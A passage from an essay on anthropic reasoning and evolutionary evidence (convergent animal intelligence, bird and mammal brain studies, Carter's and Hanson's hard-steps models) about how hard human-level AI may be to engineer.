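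SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which *Noonday argument* (2023) calls the most notorious argument of its type. You are roughly the 70 billionth human. If there will be 200 billion humans in total, a random human has a 1 in 200 billion chance of having your place in the order of births. If there will be 200 trillion, the chance is a thousand times smaller. Your place therefore favours the shorter future by a factor of 1,000, before we consider risks such as wars or asteroids. SIA cancels this exactly, because it favours the longer future by the same factor for containing a thousand times as many people.

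*Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* claims that every alternative to SIA must accept the Doomsday Argument. Bostrom and Ćirković disagree. They prefer a theory in which a person's reference class can change with what the person knows at a given moment, and they say this leaves the Doomsday Argument inconclusive even without assuming SIA. However, their theory allows more freedom in choosing the reference class, and that freedom was Neal's original complaint.

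### Conditioning on all the evidence

Neal would drop both rules. He proposes full non-indexical conditioning, in which you update on everything you know, including all your memories. Your evidence is that someone with exactly those memories exists. "Non-indexical" means that the evidence doesn't include the further fact that this person is you.

In the example with a billion planets, any given civilisation has an extremely small chance, q, of containing a person with precisely your memories. With M civilisations, the chance that such a person exists somewhere is about M × q, as long as M × q is far below 1. There are 100 million civilisations on "easy" and 1,000 on "hard", so the ratio of the two chances is again 100,000 to 1. Neal's method gives the same answer as SIA here, and he says it usually does. The method needs no reference class, and its basic principle, that one should not throw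 away evidence, is hard to dispute.

It has a limit, however, because in a big enough universe someone with your exact memories would almost certainly exist even on "hard", and the odds would return to even. Ordinary science would suffer too, because for every possible misleading result, someone somewhere would have seen it. Neal sets such universes aside when dealing with the standard puzzles, and he warns against trusting extreme thought experiments. But Hard Intelligence is itself extreme. For a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to produce anyone, the universe would probably have to be so large that Neal's restriction becomes difficult to maintain.

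Chalmers returned to the issue in *The Singularity: A Reply* and called himself "fairly sympathetic" to the self-indication assumption (SIA). He still gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, because he thought selection effects and the complexity of evolution raised enough doubt about it.

One simple way to handle doubt about the rules is to average the probabilities they give. Someone who gave SSA and SIA equal weight would put "easy" at about 75% in the universe of a billion planets, halfway between 50% and nearly 100%. That is a modest gain from the 50% they started with, and someone who started out confident of "hard" would get a different result. Philosophers who accept SIA can be much more confident, but their confidence comes from a disputed rule of reasoning and almost nothing about biology. Under SSA, further evidence has to come from details of the record that observers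 weren't bound to find, including the dates of important steps.

### From evolution to engineers

Even if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, premise 3 of the argument from problem difficulty could still be false. Engineers have far less time and far fewer trials than evolution had. In Shulman's comparison, they rely instead on theory, planning and deliberate search.

Whether evolution or human engineering does better depends on the problem. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are relatively hard for evolution and easy for modern societies. A jet engine is useless until it is nearly complete, so natural selection could not easily have reached one through small changes that each helped an animal to survive. But no engineer has built a mosquito-sized machine that finds its own fuel, repairs itself and makes copies of itself, while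 evolution has produced countless species of insects that do.

Shulman therefore treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. If blind search can find something, an intelligent search should need less effort, though how much less will vary by problem. But a bound set by the resources of a whole planet may far exceed the resources available to engineers. The size of the gap depends partly on how much computing it would take to simulate evolution.

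Shulman and Bostrom also warn that premise 3 can make the argument circular. Believing it requires optimism about AI researchers' problem-solving skills, and the evidence for that optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, for example from what those researchers have achieved so far. Someone who is optimistic enough doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect researchers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. The argument is therefore most useful to people who think engineers can probably match evolution where its task was easy, but not where it was extremely lucky.

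Even if intelligence was extremely hard to evolve, it may be easier to engineer. The lucky events might have been the origin of life, the first complex cells or even the layout of the Solar System, all of which Shulman and Bostrom list as places where observation selection effects could hide a rare accident. An engineer with a computer doesn't need to repeat any of them. Hard Intelligence would be bad news for AI mainly if the luck lay in the design of brains.

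Even if intelligence was very hard to evolve, researchers could copy the brain's design. Chalmers prefers an argument from brain emulation to the one from evolution. The emulation argument works equally well whether brains are common or exist on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because it starts from a brain that already exists. Emulation may be slow to arrive, however. In his reply to critics, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections very well, another century for the remaining structure that matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

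## Why animal intelligence evolved repeatedly and human-level intelligence once

The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors. Clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life can therefore be strong evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, even under the self-sampling assumption.

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. Suppose ten animal lineages besides ours had a chance to evolve flexible learning and tool use, and at least three did. If each had a 30% chance, at least three would succeed 62% of the time. If each had a chance of one in a thousand, that would happen about once in 8 million times. The result would therefore favour the 30% figure by about 5 million to 1, even without counting humans.

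These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the lineages succeeded or failed independently. A trait that several lineages inherited from one ancestor counts only once, as with Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, so the result depends heavily on when that ancestor lived and what it was like.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Shulman and Bostrom discuss three kinds of animal whose lines separated from ours at very different times.

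| Animal | Age of the last ancestor shared with humans | What that ancestor was like |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years | A tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system |
| Crows | about 300 million years | A land vertebrate that already had a forebrain |
| Elephants | about 100 million years | A small mammal that already had a neocortex |

The octopus is the best example of intelligence that evolved independently of vertebrates. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was a worm, whose descendants also include earthworms and nematodes, which have stayed much simpler. Octopuses evolved about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in the arms, and a brain that surrounds the gullet. They have more nervous tissue relative to body size than fish or reptiles. They remember, signal to each other visually and use tools.

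Elephants use tools, have some sense of number, and may be comparable to great apes in intelligence. But they inherited a mammalian brain, so they are evidence only that such a brain can become large and capable more than once.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve is the sum of the probabilities of each particular way it could be hard. Suppose that, before learning about these animals, you gave a 20% probability to complex learning, memory and tool use being the main barrier between a worm and a human, 30% to all other barriers, and 50% to intelligence not being hard to evolve. If convergence rules out the first barrier, the remaining probabilities rescale, and the probability that intelligence is not hard to evolve rises from 50% to 62.5%. The increase is modest because the other barriers remain possible.

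### How separately bird and mammal brains evolved

Clever behaviour in crows and apes could still depend on brain circuits that both inherited from a common ancestor. Those circuits would be in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. The mammalian pallium includes the neocortex, a layered sheet, while the bird pallium consists mostly of clumps of neurons, many of them in the dorsal ventricular ridge.

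Sensory information takes a similar route through the brains of birds and mammals. Input neurons in the pallium receive signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. They pass the signals to neurons that integrate them and send the result to output neurons, which connect to the rest of the brain. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether the last common ancestor of the two groups, about 320 million years ago, already had this three-stage circuit.

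Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied embryos to address the question in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Science, February 2025). They reasoned that an inherited circuit should develop from the same embryonic region, in the same order, in every species that has it. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that cells absorb when they copy their DNA, which labels the neurons born around that time. They then reconstructed the order in which the circuit formed from where the labelled neurons ended up. They also studied geckos and compared both animals with mice.

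The neurons form in a different order in chicks and mice. In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice several other kinds form before them. The last neurons to form in a mouse's neocortex become integrators, but the last to form in the chick's ridge don't join the circuit. The two circuits also come from different regions of the embryo. The region that produces the ridge in birds produces mainly the amygdala and smell-related areas in mammals.

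Rueda-Alaña and colleagues then measured which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, were similar in chicks and mice, but excitatory neurons, which stimulate other neurons and carry signals through the circuit, had mostly diverged. Finally, the researchers simulated networks that grew at the rates observed in each species. The chick and mouse networks developed similar spontaneous activity despite growing in different orders, which suggests that similar demands shaped both. The simulation is weaker evidence because the networks had random connections and did not have to solve any task.

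In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) made an atlas of the whole chicken pallium by measuring gene activity in 91,829 cells from adult chickens. They then compared it with data from mice and lizards. Nearly all the inhibitory neuron types had a clear match in mice, as did the main excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Elsewhere, most excitatory types had diverged, although neurons in one part of the bird pallium matched some in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

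The atlas also shows that the gene activity of neurons in two regions of the chicken pallium partly converges late in development, even though the regions start from different parts of the embryo. Similar neurons in crows and monkeys could therefore have separate evolutionary origins.

Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) calls the *Science* studies the best evidence yet that birds and mammals evolved the pathways behind their intelligence independently. That seems fair, with some reservations. Fernando García-Moreno helped lead both teams, so the studies are not fully independent. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume inherited circuits must develop in the same way, whereas other researchers count cells with matching gene activity as inherited even if they develop differently. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial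 regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes a long-standing debate about which regions of the pallium correspond across vertebrates.

One of the gecko's brain circuits forms in the same order as the mammalian neocortex, and another forms in the same order as the chick's ridge. Perhaps the common ancestor of mammals, birds and geckos had some version of the first circuit, and birds later changed it.

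Both teams studied chickens, which aren't considered especially intelligent. Their results cover circuits that all birds have, but not what crows added to them. At most, we can conclude that a brain can support crow-like intelligence without the particular excitatory neurons or growth sequence of a mammal's neocortex. It may still need the inhibitory neurons and the hippocampus, which birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor.

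### What repeated origins leave open

Animal brains might work well up to a certain level and then be very hard to improve. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat everyone at chess but are of little use as a starting point for general intelligence. If the crow's brain is similarly limited, its evolution is evidence about how hard it is to produce crow-level intelligence, but perhaps not higher levels. No one has found a good way to test whether it is limited. Flight restricts the size of a crow's brain, so its small size doesn't show that the design would fail at a larger one.

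The common ancestor of all these animals might also have been extraordinarily lucky. Humans, octopuses and flies have very different eyes, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and a regulatory gene called PAX6, which their common ancestor already had. Similarly, some obscure feature of early neurons may have made large brains possible half a billion years later. If so, observers would find clever animals on many branches of their planet's tree of life without seeing that they all depended on luck in a shared ancestor.

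Shulman lists three possibilities that the evidence from animal intelligence leaves open. The nervous system of intelligent animals' common ancestor may have been unusually easy to extend, the step from animals like crows and chimpanzees to humans may be very hard, or human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a simple nervous system.

Shulman and Bostrom take fairly seriously the possibility that neurons evolved through rare luck, since computer models of neurons could lack something subtle that matters. One way to test this is to look for a second origin of neurons. In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from the genome of a comb jelly, a transparent sea animal, that its neurons evolved separately from ours. Other biologists disagree. If Moroz is right, neurons evolved more than once, although no comb jelly has evolved a large brain.

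Earth might also be unusually favourable. Its geology, its place in the Solar System and its long history without an impact that wiped out all life helped every lineage, so even many intelligent species on Earth would not show whether other planets offer the same conditions. This kind of luck matters when estimating how many civilisations exist, though engineers trying to build general intelligence can mostly ignore it.

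### Brain size and the end of the dinosaurs

A more specific version of this worry concerns the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago. The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body size. For mammals, a common version is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams.

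A 65-kilogram person with a 1,350-gram brain has an encephalization quotient (EQ), the ratio of actual brain mass to that expected for the animal's body size, of about 7. In older charts, fossil EQs were flat throughout the age of the dinosaurs and rose immediately afterward. If dinosaurs kept other animals' brains small, then crows, elephants and humans all owe their intelligence to the same chance event, the dinosaurs' extinction, and are not independent evidence that a planet like Earth will produce intelligent animals.

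Newer fossil studies support only part of this. Timothy Rowe and colleagues scanned skulls of early relatives of mammals in 2011 and found that relative brain size had already grown in two bursts by the Early Jurassic, while dinosaurs were around, apparently driven largely by a better sense of smell. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported that mammals' relative brain size at first fell after the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Several lineages independently evolved much larger brains around ten million years later. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that competition in newly crowded ecosystems drove this growth.

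Birds fit the older account better. Daniel Ksepka and colleagues (2020) compared more than 2,000 modern birds with fossils and inferred that major shifts in relative brain size came soon after the asteroid impact. But EQ doesn't measure how densely neurons are packed. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that crow and parrot brains contain about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Nobody can count the neurons of most extinct animals, or trace the history of octopus brains, which are soft and rarely fossilise.

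The extinction may therefore have been shared luck for birds and mammals, so they should count as less than two full cases when estimating how often planets produce clever animals. The objection matters much less to the question of whether large brains are hard to design, because birds and mammals still had to evolve theirs separately, even if an asteroid removed their competitors.

### Explaining the single case: improbability

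The known cases of convergent evolution in animal intelligence fall well short of the human level. Human-level intelligence appears to have evolved only once, which would make it an evolutionary singularity. Many biologists infer that such traits are improbable. The biologist Ernst Mayr, for example, thought eyes "not at all improbable" because they had evolved perhaps 40 times, as Mills and colleagues recount. He thought human intelligence was improbable.

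The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1964 that human-like intelligence was unlikely to evolve. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) summarises the reasoning that Simpson, Mayr and others shared. Natural selection has no goal and acts only on what helps animals now, and very few of the enormous number of possible evolutionary paths lead to a species like ours. Tipler also cites the biologist Francisco Ayala, who put the chance of an intelligent species evolving on an Earthlike planet with single-celled life at less than 1 in 10^1,000,000.

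Such numbers can mislead, because the probability of any one exact history is tiny. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet every shuffle produces some order. The relevant probability is the share of possible histories that lead to *any* species able to do science, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Mayr also argued that intelligence on Earth is limited to chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, and would not have appeared without them. Octopuses are not chordates, so his argument works only if intelligence means something well above what octopuses have.

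In 2009, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver treated Australia, Madagascar and South America as natural experiments, because each had been isolated for tens of millions of years. If human-level intelligence were a likely outcome wherever mammals live, it might have evolved in one of these places, but it didn't. This is evidence against the idea that such intelligence evolves quickly and reliably. It is weaker evidence that such intelligence almost never evolves, because three landmasses are a small sample and each had fewer species than the rest of the world.

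Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, explains why uniqueness alone is weak evidence of how improbable intelligence is. Once one intelligent species has arisen, a second would be absent about 99% of the time if the chance of intelligence were 1 in 100, and practically always if it were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. These probabilities are too close for the absence of a second species to show which hypothesis is right. Lacki's method, which starts from uncertainty about how many conditions intelligence requires, gives an 18% chance that other civilisations exist in the observable universe. Different assumptions move this between 1.4% and 47%.

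If human-level intelligence evolved only once because it was improbable, then an Earth without humans would probably never produce another species with it, however long crows and octopuses had to evolve. The difficulty for engineers again depends on whether the luck lay in the design of brains. A rare change in how brains learn would be a real obstacle, but engineers would not have to repeat a rare sequence of events such as life in trees that gave our ancestors grasping hands, followed by a drying climate that pushed them onto the ground.

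### The first species blocks the rest

Mills and colleagues, a team of earth scientists and astronomers, argue that a trait that evolved only once need not have been improbable. The first lineage to evolve it may have taken the available resources and prevented others from succeeding. Biologists call this a priority effect.

For example, microbes evolved two main ways of living on light, one using retinal and the other chlorophyll. According to a study by Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff, chlorophyll systems make better use of the light, and retinal systems make better use of the protein the cell has to build. Both persist because neither can displace the other, but each keeps new systems of its own type from becoming established. The count of two therefore reflects the number of available niches rather than the difficulty of evolving a way to use light.

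A successful lineage may also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call this "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began in an atmosphere with almost no oxygen, and photosynthetic microbes later added large amounts of it. A second origin of life would now be much harder, even if the first was easy.

Humans may have prevented other species from developing technology. They are the dominant tool users almost everywhere and have driven many species to extinction. Several human species were alive 100,000 years ago and only one remains, though researchers dispute how far *Homo sapiens* caused the others to disappear. Shulman and Bostrom argue that a clever species would need to be able to handle objects to have this effect. Dolphins with human intellects but no hands would be much less likely to prevent apes from developing technology.

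Blocking is not even necessary to explain why no unrelated species has joined us. Suppose that human-level intelligence arose somewhere on Earth every ten million years on average. The chance of a second origin within 300,000 years of the first would be

1 − e^(−0.03), or about 3%.

Humans have not existed long enough for a second origin of human-level intelligence to be likely. Blocking by humans cannot explain why no species reached that level before us, since animals lived for hundreds of millions of years with no dominant tool-user to hold them back. The blocking account therefore requires some other obstacle that lasted until recently. Mills and colleagues propose one such obstacle, the time needed for oxygen levels and ecosystems to become suitable.

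If the priority-effect explanation is correct, each planet would have one technological species at a time, however easily such species evolve, and another would eventually appear if humans vanished without ruining the environment. The single human case would then be very poor evidence that intelligence is hard to design. Engineers face no comparable barrier, because when one laboratory builds a capable system, its competitors still have their computers, and seeing that something works usually makes it easier to copy.

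### Earlier cases disappeared

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij proposed in 2006 that many innovations that seem to have evolved only once actually evolved more often, and that the evidence has been lost. Mills and colleagues describe two of his tests. In the first, he compared the dates of apparently unique innovations with those of innovations known to have evolved repeatedly, and found that the apparently unique ones were significantly more likely to be older than 540 million years. In the second, he looked at groups that had fairly recently evolved a repeated innovation, such as a tooth that some marine snails use in hunting. Between 50% and 75% of the groups with a fossil record had five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no evidence that they had the innovation.

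An evolutionary step that seems to have happened only once may have happened more than once, with the other cases lost to extinction. The ancestor of plants and many algae gained photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second case.

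The idea that other cases existed but their evidence was lost works best for traits that are ancient, microscopic and confined to a few species. Human-level intelligence is none of these. It appeared very recently, and stone tools make it easy to detect, except in a species that worked mostly in wood. The idea also predicts that people will find more cases as they search, as they did for photosynthesis. For human-level intelligence, the search has so far found only our close relatives.

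If human-level intelligence also evolved before humans, it is easier to evolve than it looks, which would be somewhat encouraging for engineers. But they should not rely on this possibility, because the hypothesis that it happened predicts that we would find no evidence of it.

### Intelligence rarely pays

Perhaps many lineages could have evolved further towards human intelligence but would have gained nothing by it. A human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Larger brains also tend to take longer to mature, and animals that usually die young have little time to use what they learn. By one account, our ancestors had enough energy for their brains only because a better diet let them manage with a smaller gut.

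Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions whether general intelligence helps a species to survive at all. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and sharks have survived at least four of the five largest mass extinctions. Klotz argues that mass extinctions did not favour clever species, and that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that gives a species new ways to destroy itself.

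Comparing *Homo sapiens* with horseshoe crabs is unfair, because *Homo sapiens* is one species and horseshoe crabs are a group of many, most of them extinct. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with the whole primate lineage, or *Homo sapiens* with the average mammal species, which lasts roughly a million years. Choosing the longest survivors also leaves out the far larger number of simple species that died out. Klotz himself cites a study that found lower death rates among bird species with relatively large brains.

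Another problem with using survival over millions of years to explain why intelligence is rare is that natural selection mostly favours whatever helps individuals reproduce now. The possibility that a species' descendants might one day build nuclear weapons would not stop it from becoming cleverer. The extra food and slow growth that intelligence requires are a better explanation, because they disadvantage individuals immediately.

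Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson gave a more precise reason in their 1996 paper *Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare*. Many animals learn from each other, but in nearly all of them each generation learns only what an individual could have discovered alone. Humans accumulate improvements, so a person can learn to build a kayak that nobody could have invented in a lifetime. Boyd and Richerson argued that the ability to learn such things by close observation has difficulty spreading when it first appears, because the first animal to have it spends energy on extra brain tissue but lives among others who know nothing complicated enough to be worth copying.

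A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trap. Let *x* be the share of the population with the ability. Suppose that it costs 2% of an animal's expected offspring, that a complex skill adds 10%, and that the chance of finding someone to learn the skill from is equal to *x*. The net advantage is then

10% × x − 2%.

When the ability to imitate is rare, it is a disadvantage, and selection removes it. Once more than 20% of the population has it, it becomes an advantage and spreads to everyone. A species that would benefit greatly from imitation might therefore never evolve it. To get past the threshold, the ability might have to evolve first for some other purpose. Boyd and Richerson suggested that our ancestors may have become good at working out what others were thinking because it helped them socially, and that this then made them good at imitation.

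This explanation predicts roughly the pattern biologists find, with clever animals on many branches of the evolutionary tree, social learning in many of them, and cumulative culture in very few. It also predicts that species will sometimes evolve smaller brains when food is scarce. *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human from an Indonesian island, had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres. Some researchers think it descended from *Homo erectus*, whose brain was about twice as large, though others think its ancestors always had small brains.

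Of the four explanations, this one is the most encouraging for engineers, because it attributes the obstacle to trade-offs an animal faces and doesn't require the design itself to be difficult. A machine can use far more power than a brain, and it doesn't have to find food during a long childhood. Developers can also give it centuries of accumulated human knowledge from the start, so it never has to be the first good learner in a population with nothing to teach. Klotz warns that even a well-aligned AGI would inherit the self-destructive tendencies of general intelligence. If he is right, that is a reason to be cautious about building one, not evidence that building one is harder.

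## What the timing of human evolution suggests

Intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on Earth. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but the time it took could have been different. That timing can therefore be evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, even under the self-sampling assumption. In 1983 Brandon Carter argued from it that intelligent life is extremely rare.

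### Carter's argument

Carter compared three lengths of time:

- The time that evolution took to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth. He put this at nearly 5 billion years, the age of the planet.
- The time for which the planet can support life. He put this at 10 billion years, the time the Sun takes to burn its hydrogen.
- The time that evolution would need on average to produce a scientific civilisation if a planet like Earth stayed habitable forever. Nobody knows how to calculate this from biology.

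The first two differ only by a factor of two, although nothing obvious connects them. One depends on mutation and natural selection, the other on nuclear fusion in a star.

The third, the time intelligence normally takes to evolve, could be anything from millions of years to many trillions. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, it would be a coincidence if this time were close to the lifetime of the Sun, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were 100 million years, intelligence would nearly always appear on young planets, and we should expect to live on one. If it were a trillion years, nearly every planet would become uninhabitable before intelligence appeared. On the few exceptions, intelligence would usually not have appeared early in the planet's habitable period. Since we live on a middle-aged planet, Carter concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve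 than a planet stays habitable.

The argument assumes that nothing delayed evolution. According to Mills and colleagues, Carter found it "hard to think of any particular reason" for a long delay. Many earth scientists disagree.

Carter's figure for the habitable period also turned out to be too long. The Sun grows brighter as it ages, and long before its hydrogen runs out, it will make the Earth too hot for complex life or leave too little carbon dioxide for plants. In the models that Mills and colleagues cite, plants survive for another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. If the lower figure is right, humans appeared after about four-fifths of the habitable period had passed.

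### Hanson's locks

A hard step is a necessary evolutionary step that would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with a die. This takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy for someone with hundreds of throws and hard for someone with a dozen.

The hardest steps need not have taken the longest, as the economist Robin Hanson (1998) showed in *The Great Filter* with a story about locks. Someone has to open five combination locks, one after another, by guessing at random. The locks have between one and five dials, so the easiest takes 36 seconds on average and the hardest 100 hours. The person has only one hour to open all five, and you hear only about the people who succeed.

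Among those successes, the two easiest locks take close to their usual times. The third lock, which normally takes an hour, averages 12 minutes. The fourth and fifth, which normally take 10 and 100 hours, each average about 14 minutes, as does the time left at the end.

This is because, if a single lock usually takes 100 hours to open, the chance of opening it is almost the same in every minute of the first hour. Someone who does open it within that hour is therefore about equally likely to do so early or late. The same is true of a lock that usually takes a million years.

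| Average time to open the lock | Chance of opening it within an hour | Share of those successes that come in the first half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | more than 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 62% |
| 10 hours | 10% | 51% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 50% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 9 billion | 50% |

Making a hard evolutionary step even less likely reduces how often it succeeds, but barely changes the timing of the successes. A geologist therefore cannot tell from the date of a hard step whether it was fairly unlikely or astronomically unlikely.

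### Estimating the number of hard steps

Timing can help show how many hard steps there were, though not how hard each one was. Let λ₁ be the chance per year of the first hard step, λ₂ the chance per year of the second once the first has happened, and so on up to λₙ. Because the steps are hard, each λ multiplied by the available time is small.

If the steps could happen in any order, the chance of completing step *i* by time *t* would be about λᵢt, and the chance of completing all *n* would be the product of these. If they have to happen in one particular order, only one of the n! possible orders will do. The chance of finishing by time *t* is then

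P(t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* objects that Carter treated the steps as independent when each can probably happen only after the one before, and that he therefore overestimated the chance of success. With five steps, requiring an order makes success 120 times less likely. But this doesn't affect the timing. If the planet is habitable for a total time *T*, the share of successful planets that finish within a fraction *f* of it is

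P(fT) / P(T) = fⁿ.

The λs and the n! cancel, so only the number of steps matters. For example, suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Then *f* is 0.80. With seven hard steps, 0.80⁷, or about 21%, of successful planets would reach our stage as early as we did.

On planets where intelligence evolves, the hard steps fall like *n* points scattered at random along a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, the last of which is the time between the arrival of intelligence and the end of habitability. All the gaps have the same average length, *T* / (*n* + 1). According to Shulman and Bostrom, Carter proved this for steps of equal difficulty, and Hanson found by simulation that it is approximately true when difficulties vary.

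If our leftover time is typical, then 5.5 / (n + 1) = 1.1, so *n* is 4. The table shows how well other values of *n* fit. Its last column gives the probability that intelligence would arrive at about the 80% mark, relative to the probability with one hard step.

| Hard steps | Share of successes by the 80% mark | Average time left, in billions of years | Relative probability of arriving at about the 80% mark |
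|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 0.05 | 1 in 40 million |

The date when humans evolved fits four hard steps only about twice as well as one, and ten slightly better than one. So the date is weak evidence about the exact number of steps, but strong evidence against a hundred. On many planets where a hundred hard steps had all happened, the last would have come only tens of millions of years before the planet became uninhabitable.

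Published estimates of the number of hard steps depend heavily on how much longer Earth will remain habitable. Carter first suggested one or two, when he thought about 5 billion years remained. In 2007 he reduced the remaining time to about 1 billion years and suggested between four and eight steps. Watson (2008) used a similar figure and gave a best guess of four, with an upper limit of about ten. If 1.9 billion years remain, the formula for the average gives two or three.

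None of this limits how improbable intelligence is overall. Five hard steps might each succeed on one planet in ten or on one planet in 10²⁰⁰, and the successful planets would have the same timetable in both cases. In the second case, all five steps succeed on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario.

The tⁿ rule also makes it puzzling that we arose so early, and around a star like the Sun. Shulman and Bostrom note that about three-quarters of ordinary stars are red dwarfs, which last far longer than the Sun. If a planet has twice as long to complete five hard steps, its chance of success is 2⁵, or 32, times as high. Some red dwarfs will shine for trillions of years, so if their planets can support complex life, nearly all civilisations should arise there, much later than ours. One possible explanation is that those planets are uninhabitable. Hanson and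 three colleagues suggested another in 2021, which is that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe and leave no empty planets for latecomers.

### Comparing the model with the fossil record

Carter's 2007 list of hard steps has six entries: the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria (about 3.5 billion years ago), cells with nuclei (1.8 to 2.5 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion), large animals (0.6 billion) and human civilisation. He thought the first might have happened on Mars, but preferred five steps in total if life began on Earth. Mills and colleagues surveyed researchers' lists and found that the five most popular candidates were the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

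These five came an average of 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap was only two or three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues, who criticize the model, accept that this fits its prediction of roughly even spacing.

The candidate hard steps may fit the model too well, because they are more evenly spaced than it predicts. The gaps have equal average lengths in the model, but random points on a line are usually bunched. With five points on a line of 5.5 billion years, the shortest of the six gaps averages about 150 million years and the longest about 2.2 billion. The history of life has dozens of milestones with uncertain dates, so it is easy to find five that look regular. Some researchers also use even spacing to decide which milestones were hard steps, so it would be circular to then count that spacing as evidence for the model.

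The model also affects what we can infer from the early origin of life. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued in 2002 that the faster life began on Earth, the more probable it is on other planets, as Inference's *A Lonely Universe* recounts. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, had already given a reason for doubt. If life was the first of five hard steps, the chance that it began within the first 500 million years of a successful planet's history is

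1 − (1 − 0.5/5.5)⁵, or about 38%.

An early start is therefore unsurprising even if life almost never begins, but the exact date matters. David Kipping calculated in 2025 that if the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, as some geneticists estimate, the odds favour a rapid origin of life by at least 13 to 1. In that case the origin of life may not have been a hard step, though later steps could have been.

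### The last six million years

The hard-steps model is most useful for AI when applied to the period since the human and chimpanzee lineages split, about 6 million years ago. Suppose there were five hard steps and that the last was something in the recent evolution of humans. The other four then fell at random in the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least one of them also fell in the last 6 million is

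1 − (1 − 6/4500)⁴, or about 0.5%.

With ten hard steps in total, it would still be only about 1.2%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since the split. There may have been none, because the last hard step could have come before the split, with only easy steps after it.

This is encouraging for engineers if brain design is what makes human-level AI difficult. It means that natural selection could have reliably found all the differences between an ape's brain and a human's, with perhaps one exception, without a long series of lucky accidents. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that observation selection effects cannot have sped up the evolution of brains at hundreds or thousands of separate points.

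The limit is looser over longer periods. Animals with nervous systems have existed for roughly 600 million years. By the same calculation, there is about a 44% chance that at least one more of the five hard steps occurred in that time, and about a 9% chance that at least two more did. So the model allows for one or two rare improvements in brain design before apes existed.

These figures support only cautious conclusions. The model doesn't limit how hard any single hard step was, and one such step could stop engineers for a very long time if they had to find it by luck. An "easy" step is only easy for natural selection, which had far more time and trials than engineers have.

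Some kinds of bad luck also don't affect the dates. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that few of the early designs can be extended to human-level intelligence. Whichever design came first would fill the available niches and keep better ones from evolving. Most planets would then be stuck with a poor design, while the few with a good one would have a timetable just like ours. AI researchers could also commit to a poor design, though it is easier for them to abandon one and start again than it is for natural selection.

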